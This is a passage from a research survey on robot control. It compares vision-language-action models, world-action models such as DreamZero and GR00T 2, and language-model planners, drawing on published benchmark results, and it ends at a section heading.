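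Google also has a commercial reason to sell the orchestrator separately, because an orchestrator that works with other companies' controllers has a larger market than one that works only with Google's. Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's API, but Google supplies its VLAs only to selected partners.

As hardware gets faster, the VLA will probably take over more of the planning, starting with steps that last a few seconds. The case for a separate director is strongest when a task involves several robots, outside information or a person who may change the request. Google's releases are consistent with this forecast but can't confirm it, because the design is little more than a year old and chips have not improved enough since then to remove the limits on speed.

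Combining Google's two models wouldn't necessarily displace the language model. The result would be a larger descendant of Gemini that both interpreted requests and moved the robot, much as SIMA 2 interprets requests and acts in games. The language model would be displaced only if engineers built the combined network on something else, such as a video model, and that network also learned to work out what people want.

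## Physical Intelligence: language subtasks inside robot models

Google keeps its planner and its controller in separate models. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops robot policies, has tried both arrangements. In Hi Robot, from February 2025, a separate vision-language model sent short commands to a controller. Two months later, the company's π0.5 did both jobs with one network, which wrote each subtask in words before acting. In April 2026, π0.7 separated the jobs again and added a third model that draws a picture of each subgoal. (The names come from π, the usual symbol for a policy.)

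In all three systems, a network descended from a vision-language model turns the request into subtasks unless a person takes over. Tests of similar models show that language subtasks sometimes don't control the robot's movements.

### One chore at two levels

The two-level formula from Kadam and Parsa can be written as a single probability, with $z_t$ for the subgoal:

$$\pi(A_t, z_t \mid o_{0:t}) = \pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid I_{0:t}, \ell_t)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid I_t, q_t, z_t)$$

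As before, $\ell_t$ is the request, $I$ the camera images, $q_t$ the robot's sense of its own body and $A_t$ the next few actions.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the milk away while the fridge is shut. The high-level part assigns 80% probability to the subtask "open the fridge door" and 20% to "pick up the milk". Given the first subtask, the low-level part reaches for the fridge handle 95% of the time, and given the second, 5%. The robot reaches for the handle with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%.

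Suppose that in every training example from this kitchen, the robot opened the fridge first. The low-level part might reach for the handle 95% of the time whichever sentence it receives. The high-level part would still write sensible subtasks, but they wouldn't affect what the robot does. The high-level part controls the subgoals only to the extent that the low-level part's actions depend on $z_t$.

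| System | What chooses the subtask | What the controller receives besides camera images and joint positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A separate vision-language model | One short command in words |
| π0.5 | The same network that moves the robot | The subtask it has just written |
| π0.7 | A separate copy of the network with further training, or a person | The request, the subtask, pictures of the subgoal, and labels for speed and quality |

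### Hi Robot: a separate model gives the commands

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, wanted a robot to handle requests such as a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, and corrections such as "that's not trash". Their high-level model chose a new command every second, or immediately when the user spoke, and π0, an earlier VLA from the same company, carried out the commands. Both models started from the same three-billion-parameter vision-language model.

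The team had recordings of people operating robots remotely, divided into short skills such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The recordings didn't include complicated requests, so the team had a larger vision-language model invent them. Given the images and label for a skill, this model wrote something a user might have said to prompt that skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The high-level model then learned to predict the skill from the request.

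The team tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the evaluator didn't know which method was running. On average, Hi Robot's commands matched the user's intent over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model directing the same controller. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot started moving, and one of its commands was to "pick up bermuda triangle".

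A more informative comparison was with a version of π0 that had no high-level model but was trained on the same invented requests. This "flat" policy often cleared the whole table when the user had asked for only the yellowish things, and it handled corrections badly. Since both systems had the same data, the separate step of choosing a command probably helped. However, Hi Robot also had a second three-billion-parameter network, so some of the benefit may have come from its greater size. The scoring was also less direct for the flat policy, because the evaluator could read Hi Robot's commands but had to infer the flat policy's intent from its movements.

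When a human expert typed the commands instead, the controller carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of Hi Robot's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong subtask. In the simulated homes that Pyo and colleagues used, however, the controllers were so poor that every attempt failed. Better subtask choices help most when the controller already has the necessary skills.

### π0.5: one network writes the subtask, then acts

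Shi and colleagues wrote that the separation between their two models was "not fundamental" and that combining them was a natural next step. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, did so two months later, with the formula

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell)\;\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat\ell)$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the subtask in words, $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short run of actions, and $\theta$ is the weights of the one network that computes both terms. As in the two-level formula, the actions depend on the subtask and not directly on the request, $\ell$.

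The team collected about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of π0.5's training came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. The model could clean a kitchen or bedroom in an unfamiliar home for 10 to 15 minutes, but it had trouble with some subtasks and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

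Black and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out one data source each time, and tested each version in mock homes it had not seen before. Removing data from other robots clearly reduced performance. Removing the web data, which consisted of image captions, questions about images and the locations of objects, had no statistically significant effect on overall progress.

That result is weaker evidence against web knowledge than it seems. Every version started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, so the experiment only tested the value of further web training. With ten trials per task, it could also have missed a modest effect. In other tests, versions without the further web training were significantly worse at picking up kinds of object that the robot data didn't include, and at choosing subtasks.

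The team also kept the low-level part the same and changed what chose the subtasks. The full π0.5 did best, even better than when a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best version had been trained to predict subtasks but wrote none during the test, and took its actions directly from the request. A version not trained to predict subtasks did much worse.

Much of the benefit of language therefore came from training on it, and the robot kept that benefit without generating any text as it worked. This is the best evidence in the π0.5 paper against the need for an explicit director, but it comes from fairly simple requests, such as putting the dishes in the sink. A robot is more likely to need an explicit subtask when the request is unusual or the user changes it halfway through, as in the Hi Robot tests.

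GPT-4 did worst at choosing subtasks, although the team gave it a list of common ones to pick from. Examples of people talking a robot through a chore made up only about 11% of the subtask examples from mobile robots, but they made a large difference to π0.5. Training on robot data was clearly valuable in 2025. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind the general-purpose models of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of whether a current model would need such training.

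### π0.7: a picture of the subgoal

A sentence such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to grip the handle. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, added a world model that draws the answer. One cycle has three steps:

$$\hat\ell \sim \pi_{\text{high}}, \qquad g^\star \sim p_\psi(g \mid o_t, \hat\ell, m), \qquad a_{t:t+H} \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, \ell, \hat\ell, g^\star, m, c)$$

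The high-level policy or a person supplies the subtask, $\hat\ell$. The world model, $p_\psi$, then generates $g^\star$, a set of images showing how the scene should look from the robot's cameras when the subtask is complete. The controller chooses actions that should lead to that scene. The label $m$ specifies a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes, and $c$ specifies how the controller should express its movements. The system generates new images when the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

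This world model works from a sentence, whereas LeCun's works from an action. It receives the subtask but not the original request. In the fridge example, the high-level policy selects opening the door as the subtask, and the world model generates an image of how the open door and the gripper should look. The image is a more detailed version of the subgoal described in the sentence.

The world model has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the controller, though Ai and colleagues call it lightweight. It takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards to generate a set of pictures, during which the robot keeps using the previous set. Half of the world model is a language-model backbone that processes the instruction and the current images, so this part of the system depends on a language model too.

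The team compared π0.7 with and without the pictures:

| Test | Effect of adding subgoal pictures |
|---|---|
| Unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" | The robot followed more of them correctly |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data only showed the reverse | The pictures were critical for success |
| Folding laundry on a type of robot with no laundry data | Performance improved significantly |
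| New short tasks, such as wiping headphones | Little difference |
| New kitchen tasks, with a person giving each step | Performance improved |

With the pictures, π0.7 folded a shirt on the unfamiliar robot in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, also folding a shirt with that robot for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The soup example is more relevant to the executive core because the world model does some of the interpreting. Its picture of the gripper holding a spoon shows what the description means before the controller has to act on it.

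π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could load the fryer when a person gave it each step, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The team then used these spoken steps to train a high-level policy, which did roughly as well as live coaching on five tasks. Neither stage required new recordings of movements for those tasks. This is good evidence that the subtasks steered the controller, since a new sequence of instructions got the robot to do a new chore.

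That evidence has limits. The training data were so large that Ai and colleagues could not be sure which tasks were new to the model. Its success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks but between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

### When the instruction has little effect

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is the most widely used benchmark for VLAs. Many VLAs score above 90%, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start, so a model can do well by memorising movements.

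In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024. Success rates fell to almost zero when they moved the objects or modified the tasks. The best result they highlight was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

Their demonstrations suggest why. In one task, the robot was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before. The robot's actions depended on the scene and hardly at all on the words.

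*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven kinds of change and found that scores could fall from 95% to below 30%. Moving the camera and starting the arm in a different position were among the most harmful changes. Rewording the instruction generally did less harm, and after further experiments the team concluded in the paper's first version that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

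Later models have done better on the same benchmark. The table combines results from *LIBERO-Plus* for the first two models, *RoboSeed* (2026) for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) for the world-action model of the same name. The standard scores for the first two models come from Kadam and Parsa.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | All changes | Instruction reworded | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 23.0% | 0.8% |
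| OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning | 97.1% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 56.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 83.9% | 65.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 91.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 scored 84.6% across all the changes, the highest of fourteen models in a comparison in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That is hard to square with its poor results in *LIBERO-PRO* unless the two benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, as they probably do. Zhou and colleagues changed the task itself in some of their tests, while *LIBERO-Plus* used a language model to rewrite the instruction for the same task.

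A high score after rewording may therefore mean that the model can follow the new wording, or that it can identify the task from the scene without needing the words. OpenVLA-OFT's results suggest that it often relied on the scene. After rewording, it scored 99.0% on one group of tasks but only 53.2% on another, LIBERO-Goal, in which every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction identifies the goal. The original OpenVLA's drop to 23.0% shows that the words did affect its behaviour, but that it couldn't handle unfamiliar phrasing.

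A separate high-level model can fix the phrasing problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces a system in which a planner turns each reworded request into a subtask, so the controller never has to deal with the unfamiliar wording. The planner doesn't help the controller interpret camera images, however, and success fell to 9.8% when the researchers moved the camera.

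The clearest test of whether language steers a robot is to keep the scene the same and change the instruction. Physical Intelligence ran such a test because it had found that its own models also ignored instructions. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a particular scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore the instruction there. In their recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When asked to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin, π0.5 and its successor π0.6 struggled, while π0.7 did significantly better.

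This result is encouraging, although the company was testing its own model. It also suggests that the LIBERO failures come largely from the training data. VLAs learn to depend on language when the recordings include different instructions for similar scenes, or enough variety to have the same effect. If a robot lacks such training, a language model could write every subgoal and still have little control over what the robot does.

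### Forecasts and designs at Physical Intelligence and Figure

Chelsea Finn, Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine, three of Physical Intelligence's founders, co-wrote the π0.5 and π0.7 papers, and Finn and Levine also co-wrote the Hi Robot paper. None of the three papers predicts when VLAs will reach a given level of ability or which component will set goals in future robots.

The closest thing to a forecast about the executive core is the February 2025 suggestion that the two levels would merge. π0.5 had merged them by April, but π0.7 went back to a separate high-level policy a year later. That policy has the same design as the controller and runs on similar hardware, so the company could presumably have kept the two together. The reversal suggests that the choice is still open and that a merger in one model generation is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

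In April 2026, Ai and colleagues wrote that models able to recombine their skills on a large scale "would transform how we approach robotic learning", because people could prompt a robot, coach it and explain things to it instead of recording new movements. This implies that language will remain the way people teach robots, but a language model, a person or a future video model could choose the subgoals.

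In February 2025, the humanoid robot maker Figure announced Helix, a system in which a vision-language model sends a controller a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a sentence. The model runs seven to nine times a second, and the controller adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Like π0.7's pictures, a vector can carry details that are hard to put into words. But engineers can't read it as they can Google's written instructions, and a user couldn't coach the controller by typing a better subtask.

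Helix is a design choice, not a prediction about future robots. Like Physical Intelligence's systems, it uses a vision-language model to interpret the request, so the two companies differ mainly on the form in which that model should relay the goal.

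## Nvidia: video models as the basis of robot control

Google, Physical Intelligence and Figure all build their robot systems on vision-language models, as Nvidia did in the early versions of its GR00T series. Kadam and Parsa describe the first version, GR00T N1, as a slow vision-language model that passes features to a fast action module. In November 2026, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2, a world-action model (WAM) based instead on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models.

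Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, had predicted in April that the whole field would make this change. His forecast concerns the part of a robot that chooses its movements. When Nvidia demonstrated GR00T 2 on long tasks, a separate reasoning model still planned and checked the work.

### Three uses of Cosmos

Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video of how a scene might develop. Developers can use that video as training data, which is otherwise expensive because a person has to operate a robot to produce it. Nvidia offers Cosmos Transfer 2.5 and Cosmos Predict 2.5 for this purpose and for testing policies. In one test, synthetic data raised GR00T N1's success rate on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, from 49.6% to 57.6%. The model reached the lower rate after training on 300 demonstrations per task, and the higher rate after also training on 10,000 synthetic demonstrations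 from a method called DreamGen.

Developers can test a policy without setting up a robot by letting the policy act inside the world model, much as SIMA 2 did in Genie 3's scenes. The test is only as accurate as the model's predictions. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper from Nvidia and Stanford, reports that a model trained only on successful demonstrations could fail to predict that a robot would lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag. A developer who relied on that model would have wrongly concluded that the robot had opened the bag. The predictions improved after the researchers also trained the model on 648 recordings of robots attempting tasks.

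The third use is as the base of a policy, where engineers take a video model that already predicts how scenes change and train it further to output actions. Nvidia presents its newest generation, Cosmos 3, as a single model for all three uses. It can turn text and images into video, predict the video that follows from a robot's actions, or produce the actions themselves. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced additions to the family on 5 November.

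Only the third use puts a video model in control of the robot. Developers can train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on generated video and test it in a generated kitchen without changing how the agent gets its goals.

### Fan's forecast

Fan spoke on 20 April 2026 at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The firm's page *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) lists the endgame for robotics among the topics. Sugi (2026) summarised the talk in *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models*. Fan asked for a moment of silence for VLAs and added, "Rest in peace. Long live world action models."

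Fan's main reason was that VLAs have their capacity in the wrong place. Most of a VLA's parameters come from a model trained on language, so it is good at "knowledge and nouns" and weaker at physics and verbs. One early VLA could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It had to recognise the singer, but the movement was an ordinary push or lift. Video models, in contrast, learn about gravity, buoyancy and reflection just by predicting pixels. Fan conceded that they also break the rules of some tasks. Google's Veo 3, for example, can solve a maze by generating a video of the solution, but the video sometimes ignores the maze's geometry.

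Fan also favors video models because more training data is available for them. In practice, a person can operate a robot remotely for only about three hours a day. People wearing head-mounted cameras can record their chores for as long as they like, and a model that learns to predict video can use those recordings. Fan expects remote operation to supply a negligible share of training data within a year or two.

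That last prediction has a date and could be scored, but the one about VLAs is undated. Fan also has reasons to favour WAMs. He is a project lead of DreamZero, the WAM featured in the talk, and WAMs need far more computing power than VLAs, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a post on Nvidia's developer site, is more cautious. It predicts that WAMs will become a second major method alongside VLAs, and that the eventual winner will probably combine the two.

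Events since April fit the cautious version better. Nvidia has moved its GR00T series to a WAM, but Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, the day after GR00T 2.

### What each kind of policy learns to predict

Many VLAs and WAMs now learn by the same procedure, called flow matching. The trainer takes a correct answer from a recording, mixes it with random noise, and trains the network to point from the noise back towards the answer. To act, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own directions for a few steps. The two kinds of policy differ in what counts as the answer. In simplified form, they minimise

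$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u(A^{\tau};\,o,\ell,q,\tau)-(A-\epsilon_A)\big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WAM}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u(A^{\tau},Z^{\tau};\,o,\ell,q,\tau)-(A-\epsilon_A,\;Z-\epsilon_Z)\big\rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the camera images so far, $\ell$ is the instruction and $q$ is the robot's sense of its own body. $A$ is the recorded actions, $Z$ is the recorded future video in compressed form, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_Z$ are noise. The mixture $A^{\tau}$ equals $\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon_A$, and $Z^{\tau}$ has the same form.

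If the recording shows a robot closing a fridge, a VLA's error depends only on how well it reproduces the arm's movements. A WAM also has to predict the door swinging shut, so its training signal covers the door as well as the arm. It can learn the $Z$ part from a video with no recorded actions, such as one of a person closing a fridge by hand.

### How DreamZero turns video into movement

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a robot control model built from Wan 2.1, an openly available video model with 14 billion parameters. Given an instruction such as "untie the shoelace", DreamZero generates a short video of the robot doing so, along with the matching motor commands. It works in batches of 1.6 seconds and generates the next batch while the robot is moving. It then replaces the frames it predicted with the ones the cameras recorded,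 so errors in the video don't build up.

The team writes the model as a product of two parts:

$$\pi(o_{l:l+H},A\mid o_{0:l},\ell,q)=\underbrace{\pi(o_{l:l+H}\mid o_{0:l},\ell,q)}_{\text{predict the video}}\;\underbrace{\pi(A\mid o_{0:l+H},q)}_{\text{find the actions}}$$

The second part is an inverse dynamics model, which works out what movements would produce the scenes in the video. This is often easier than choosing movements directly from an instruction, because the video already shows the desired result. In DreamZero, one network predicts the video and the movements together.

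Speed was the main engineering problem. A direct implementation took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. The team reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven batches a second, on two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips. They did this partly by using a version of the model that removes the noise in one step instead of four. This version scored 74% at clearing a table, compared with 83% for the slower one. DreamZero still needs much more powerful hardware than current VLAs, which can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

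### DreamZero against VLAs

The team collected about 500 hours of recordings from people operating AgiBot G1 robots in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. It deliberately varied the recordings instead of repeating a few tasks many times. For a second robot, a Franka arm, it used the public Droid data. The team compared DreamZero with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. On the AgiBot, it tested two versions of each, one with the developers' earlier robot training and one that started from a plain vision-language model. It trained all four on the same recordings as DreamZero.

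The scores give credit for partial progress, and every test used unfamiliar places and objects:

| Test | DreamZero | VLAs with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the recordings | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near zero |
| AgiBot, new tasks such as ironing | 39.5% | 16.3% | Below 1% |
| Franka, new tasks | 49% | 31% and 33% | Not tested |

The paper's headline claim of a twofold improvement holds for the AgiBot, but on the Franka arm DreamZero's progress was about one and a half times that of the better VLA. DreamZero fully completed 22.5% of the new tasks, compared with 12.5% for GR00T N1.6 and 7.5% for π0.5. Each system made 40 attempts, so these rates correspond to nine, five and three successes, which are too few to rank the systems with confidence.

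The right-hand column comes closest to a comparison on equal robot data, and DreamZero does far better in it. VLAs that the team enlarged to about DreamZero's size still made no progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, and often hovered near an object without touching it. Such complete failure suggests that these VLAs had barely learned to use the robot, so the column gives little evidence of how a well-trained VLA would perform.

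The systems also used unequal amounts of computing power in training. Ye and colleagues gave each system the same number of training steps and examples per step, but a WAM requires much more computation per example. Nvidia estimates that a WAM's training sequences are often around ten times as long as a VLA's. In the same post, it roughly estimates that training DreamZero on robot data took about $9\times10^{21}$ operations, compared with fewer than $10^{21}$ for a typical VLA.

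DreamZero's advantage also shrank when the models were trained on the specific task. After training on 12 to 40 hours of recordings for each of three tasks, the VLAs with earlier robot training did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables. DreamZero was clearly better only at packing fruit. A WAM might therefore be much more useful for a household robot, which constantly meets new tasks, than for a factory robot that does one job.

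An outside test, RoboArena, supports the general result. It compares policies on real robots doing open-ended tasks. In April 2026, DreamZero had a rating of 1750 and π0.5 had 1622. If the ratings work as they do in chess, DreamZero would beat π0.5 in about two comparisons out of three.

### Learning from videos of people

Fan's argument about data depends on whether a robot can learn from people. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding 12 minutes of video of humans doing nine tasks that were new to the robot. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

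GR00T 2 provides better evidence because it used far more video. According to Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. In a controlled experiment, progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the amount of human video. In another test, a robot that had learned the task from human demonstrations alone lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper in 65% of attempts.

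Nvidia ran these tests itself. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. A task counts as completed here even if the robot failed most of its attempts. Huxiu gives the average success rate across the 50 tasks as 40%. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and to 95% with five.

### Cosmos Policy: choosing actions by predicted value

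DreamZero generates one possible future and acts on it. *Cosmos Policy* describes a smaller WAM, with two billion parameters, that can compare several possible futures before acting.

A video model such as Cosmos Predict 2 works on a sequence of compressed frames. The researchers did not change the network's structure but inserted extra "frames" filled with numbers. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence holds the current joint positions and camera images, then the next actions, then the predicted joint positions and images, and finally a predicted value. The model fills in the missing frames as it would finish a video.

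The value estimates how well the attempt will turn out:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,H-t}R\big]$$

$R$ is the final score, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and $H-t$ is the number of steps left. As in Dreamer 4, the discount $\gamma$ makes an early success worth more than a late one.

To plan, the model proposes several two-second movements. For each one, it predicts the resulting scene three times and the value of each scene five times, which gives 15 estimates. The robot then carries out the movement with the highest combined estimate. V-JEPA 2's planner also searched over actions, but it scored them by how close their predicted results were to a picture of the goal. Cosmos Policy's value function was trained on recordings of attempts and their scores, so it is closer to the trainable critic in LeCun's design.

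The system checks whether most of the estimates predict success or failure, then averages only the majority. Suppose nine estimates for one movement are 0.9 and six are 0.1, while all 15 for another movement are 0.7. A plain average favours the second movement, by 0.70 to 0.58. The majority rule discards the six low estimates and picks the first. This may work well for putting sweets in a bag, but it would be a dangerous way to enforce a guardrail, because the discarded estimates could be the ones that predict an injury.

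Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on the two hardest tasks, picking up scattered sweets and putting a sweet in a zip-seal bag. Choosing each two-second movement took about five seconds. The robot looked only one movement ahead, so it wasn't working out a sequence of movements to reach a distant goal.

Without planning, Cosmos Policy scored 98.5% on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa. The LIBERO score only slightly beats the best VLAs, and models can do well on that benchmark by memorising movements. The RoboCasa result is more impressive because the next-best systems, which reached 66.4%, used 300 demonstrations per task, while Cosmos Policy used 50. On a real two-armed robot, Cosmos Policy averaged 93.6% over four tasks, ahead of π0.5, which had trained on much more robot data but often lost its grip when handling a bag.

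### Whether the robot has to imagine the future

If the benefit of a WAM comes from training on video, the robot could skip the slow step of generating video while it works. Fast-WAM, a 2026 model, trains with video prediction but outputs only actions when it runs. Nvidia reports that Fast-WAM nearly matched LingBot-VA, a WAM that does generate video, on simulated benchmarks, even though LingBot-VA had an additional 16,000 hours of robot training. Fast-WAM also did best when its training on actions included video prediction. These results suggest that most of the gain comes from what the network learns during training.

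The time saving is large. In representative measurements from the Fast-WAM paper, WAMs that generate video took 590 to 800 milliseconds to choose a set of actions, while π0.5 took about 190. The post's author still isn't convinced, because almost all the evidence comes from simulation.

*Cosmos Policy* supports a similar conclusion, though its tests are less direct. Removing the training on future scenes and values lowered its LIBERO score by 1.5 points, and starting from random weights instead of the video model lowered it by 3.9. On a real shirt-folding task, the version with random weights scored 18.7 points lower and moved so jerkily that the researchers stopped testing it. Pretraining on video was evidently important. Predicting outcomes during the task also helped, but the 12.5-point gain came from comparing several possible futures, which neither Fast-WAM nor DreamZero does.

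Another way to save time is to predict embeddings instead of pixels, as a JEPA does. Being-H0.7 learned from 200,000 hours of human video and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations. During training, one branch of the network receives the actual future frames, encoded by a version of V-JEPA 2, and compresses them into a short summary. A second branch learns to predict that summary from the present alone. The robot uses only the second branch, so it doesn't have to generate any frames.

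A fair test of WAMs against VLAs would give both the same data and computing power, but *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* acknowledges that such tests are missing. The closest study it cites compared LingBot-VA, Cosmos Policy and π0.5 in simulation under identical disturbances. The two WAMs, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, were robust without the broad mixture of training data that π0.5 had used. That is encouraging for WAMs, but the study didn't give the models equal training data or test them on real robots.

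### The goal inside a world-action model

In DreamZero's formula, the instruction appears only in the part that predicts the video, and the actions follow from the video. Kadam and Parsa's two-level formula has the same structure, with a subgoal where DreamZero has the video. A WAM therefore does choose subgoals, each 1.6 seconds long.

The video also steers the robot in practice. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the video, which the robot then carried out faithfully. The VLAs with earlier robot training often reached towards objects and tried to grasp them whatever the instruction was, probably because grasping was common in their training. Both findings are observations rather than measurements. A language model that writes subtasks has little control over the robot if the controller ignores its instructions. If WAMs follow instructions better,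 replacing the VLA could give the language model more control.

Nothing in DreamZero changes the instruction once the robot has started. The published control loop runs "while task not done", but the model outputs only video and actions, so something outside it has to decide when the task is done. The model's visual memory covers about six seconds, so a robot wiping a long counter would soon have no record of where it began. Cosmos Policy has no memory of earlier images. Its value estimate could in principle help detect success, but the paper uses it only to choose between movements, and it learned from scores that people assigned.

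It is also unclear how well a video model would interpret a vague request. DreamZero reads instructions through Wan's text encoder, which the team left unchanged, and the tests used direct requests such as shaking hands or removing a hat from a mannequin. Nvidia's post describes an informal trial in which Veo 3.1 received one image of a robot beside a toaster, with an instruction to push the lever and then pick up an orange. The generated robot did the steps in the right order, but it didn't push the lever all the way down, and its gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. The prompt specified both steps and their order, so Veo didn't have to work out a plan from a broader aim.

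Ye and colleagues call DreamZero a "System 1" model, one that reacts quickly without deliberate reasoning. They expect long tasks to require either a separate System 2 planner or a WAM with a much longer memory.

### Language models around and above the WAM

Several recent systems put a language model back into the same network. Motus and BagelVLA each combine a vision-language component, a video generator and an action component, which have separate weights but exchange information at every layer. Being-H0.7 also includes a vision-language model for understanding the scene. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* says there are few such systems mainly because training language and video models together is expensive.

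Nvidia adopted a related design for Cosmos 3. One half of the network, the reasoner, is a vision-language model that interprets text, images and video. Nvidia calls it the "brain" of the system. The other half, the generator, produces future video and actions. It always depends on the reasoner, which can also run alone. A policy that starts from Cosmos 3 therefore also starts partly from a language model, which weakens the contrast Fan drew in April. This doesn't make the reasoner a full executive core, because interpreting a scene for the generator is a smaller job than deciding when to abandon a goal.

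Huxiu reports that an upper-level reasoning model plans and checks the work, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements and recovers from mishaps. In continuous assembly of three kinds of toy, the robot succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each kind. Nvidia hasn't shown how GR00T 2 performs without the upper model, so it is unclear how much the planning contributed to this result. Docca lists control by AI agents among GR00T 2's main features. An agent can call the model through a programming interface, run its skills in sequence and respond to errors.

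This arrangement matches another part of Fan's April talk. Sugi reports that one milestone Fan expects is a "physical API", through which people could configure fleets of robots as they now configure software. Fan didn't specify what would call this API, but by November general-purpose language models were an obvious candidate. While presenting GR00T 2, Fan joked that winter was coming for robotics researchers because such models could now control robots directly.

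Language models are still slow at controlling robots. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra needs 18.56 seconds for one decision on a simulated robotics benchmark, while a fast version of GR00T 2 needs about 0.124 seconds. At GPT-6 Astra's speed, a language model can decide which toy part comes next but can't correct a slipping grip.

Fan's forecast could therefore come true without displacing the language model from the executive role. If every robot maker replaced its VLA with a WAM, the new controllers would still need something to give them instructions and decide when to stop. A WAM would become a rival for that role if it could remember hours instead of seconds, turn a vague request into a plan and recognise when the plan had failed. Some of the hybrids might manage this, but they would still include a language model. Cortex 2.0, from the start-up Sereact, instead generates several possible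 futures and scores them for progress, risk and efficiency before the robot moves. The world model thus helps determine how the robot carries out a task, under criteria that its engineers chose.

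## General-purpose language models as agents without a separate planner

The largest developers of language models are building a simpler kind of agent, in which one model interprets the request, works out the steps, calls tools, keeps notes and decides when to stop. They improve it with reinforcement learning instead of putting another component in charge. This is already the usual design for coding agents. Since September 2026, the same general-purpose models have also done surprisingly well at operating robots.

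### How one model runs the agent

Suppose a resident asks an agent to change the weekly grocery order so that less milk goes to waste. The language model writes some text, part of which is a command to a tool, such as a search of past orders. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Each step has the form

$$x_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \ell,\; x_{1:t-1},\; r_{1:t-1},\; m)$$

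where $\ell$ is the request, $x_t$ is whatever the model writes at step $t$, $r_{1:t-1}$ is the results of its earlier commands and $m$ is any notes it saved from previous sessions. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another command, or when it reaches a limit that the operator has set.

The resident still supplies the overall goal, but the language model turns it into a working objective, sets the subgoals and usually decides when the task is finished. The agent still plans without a separate planning module, in the sense that the model can write out several options and compare them before acting.

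Reinforcement learning shapes this behaviour before deployment. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, for example by running software tests, and training makes the successful sequences of text more likely. In use, the agent takes its goal from each request, as SIMA 2 does.

### What the developers expect

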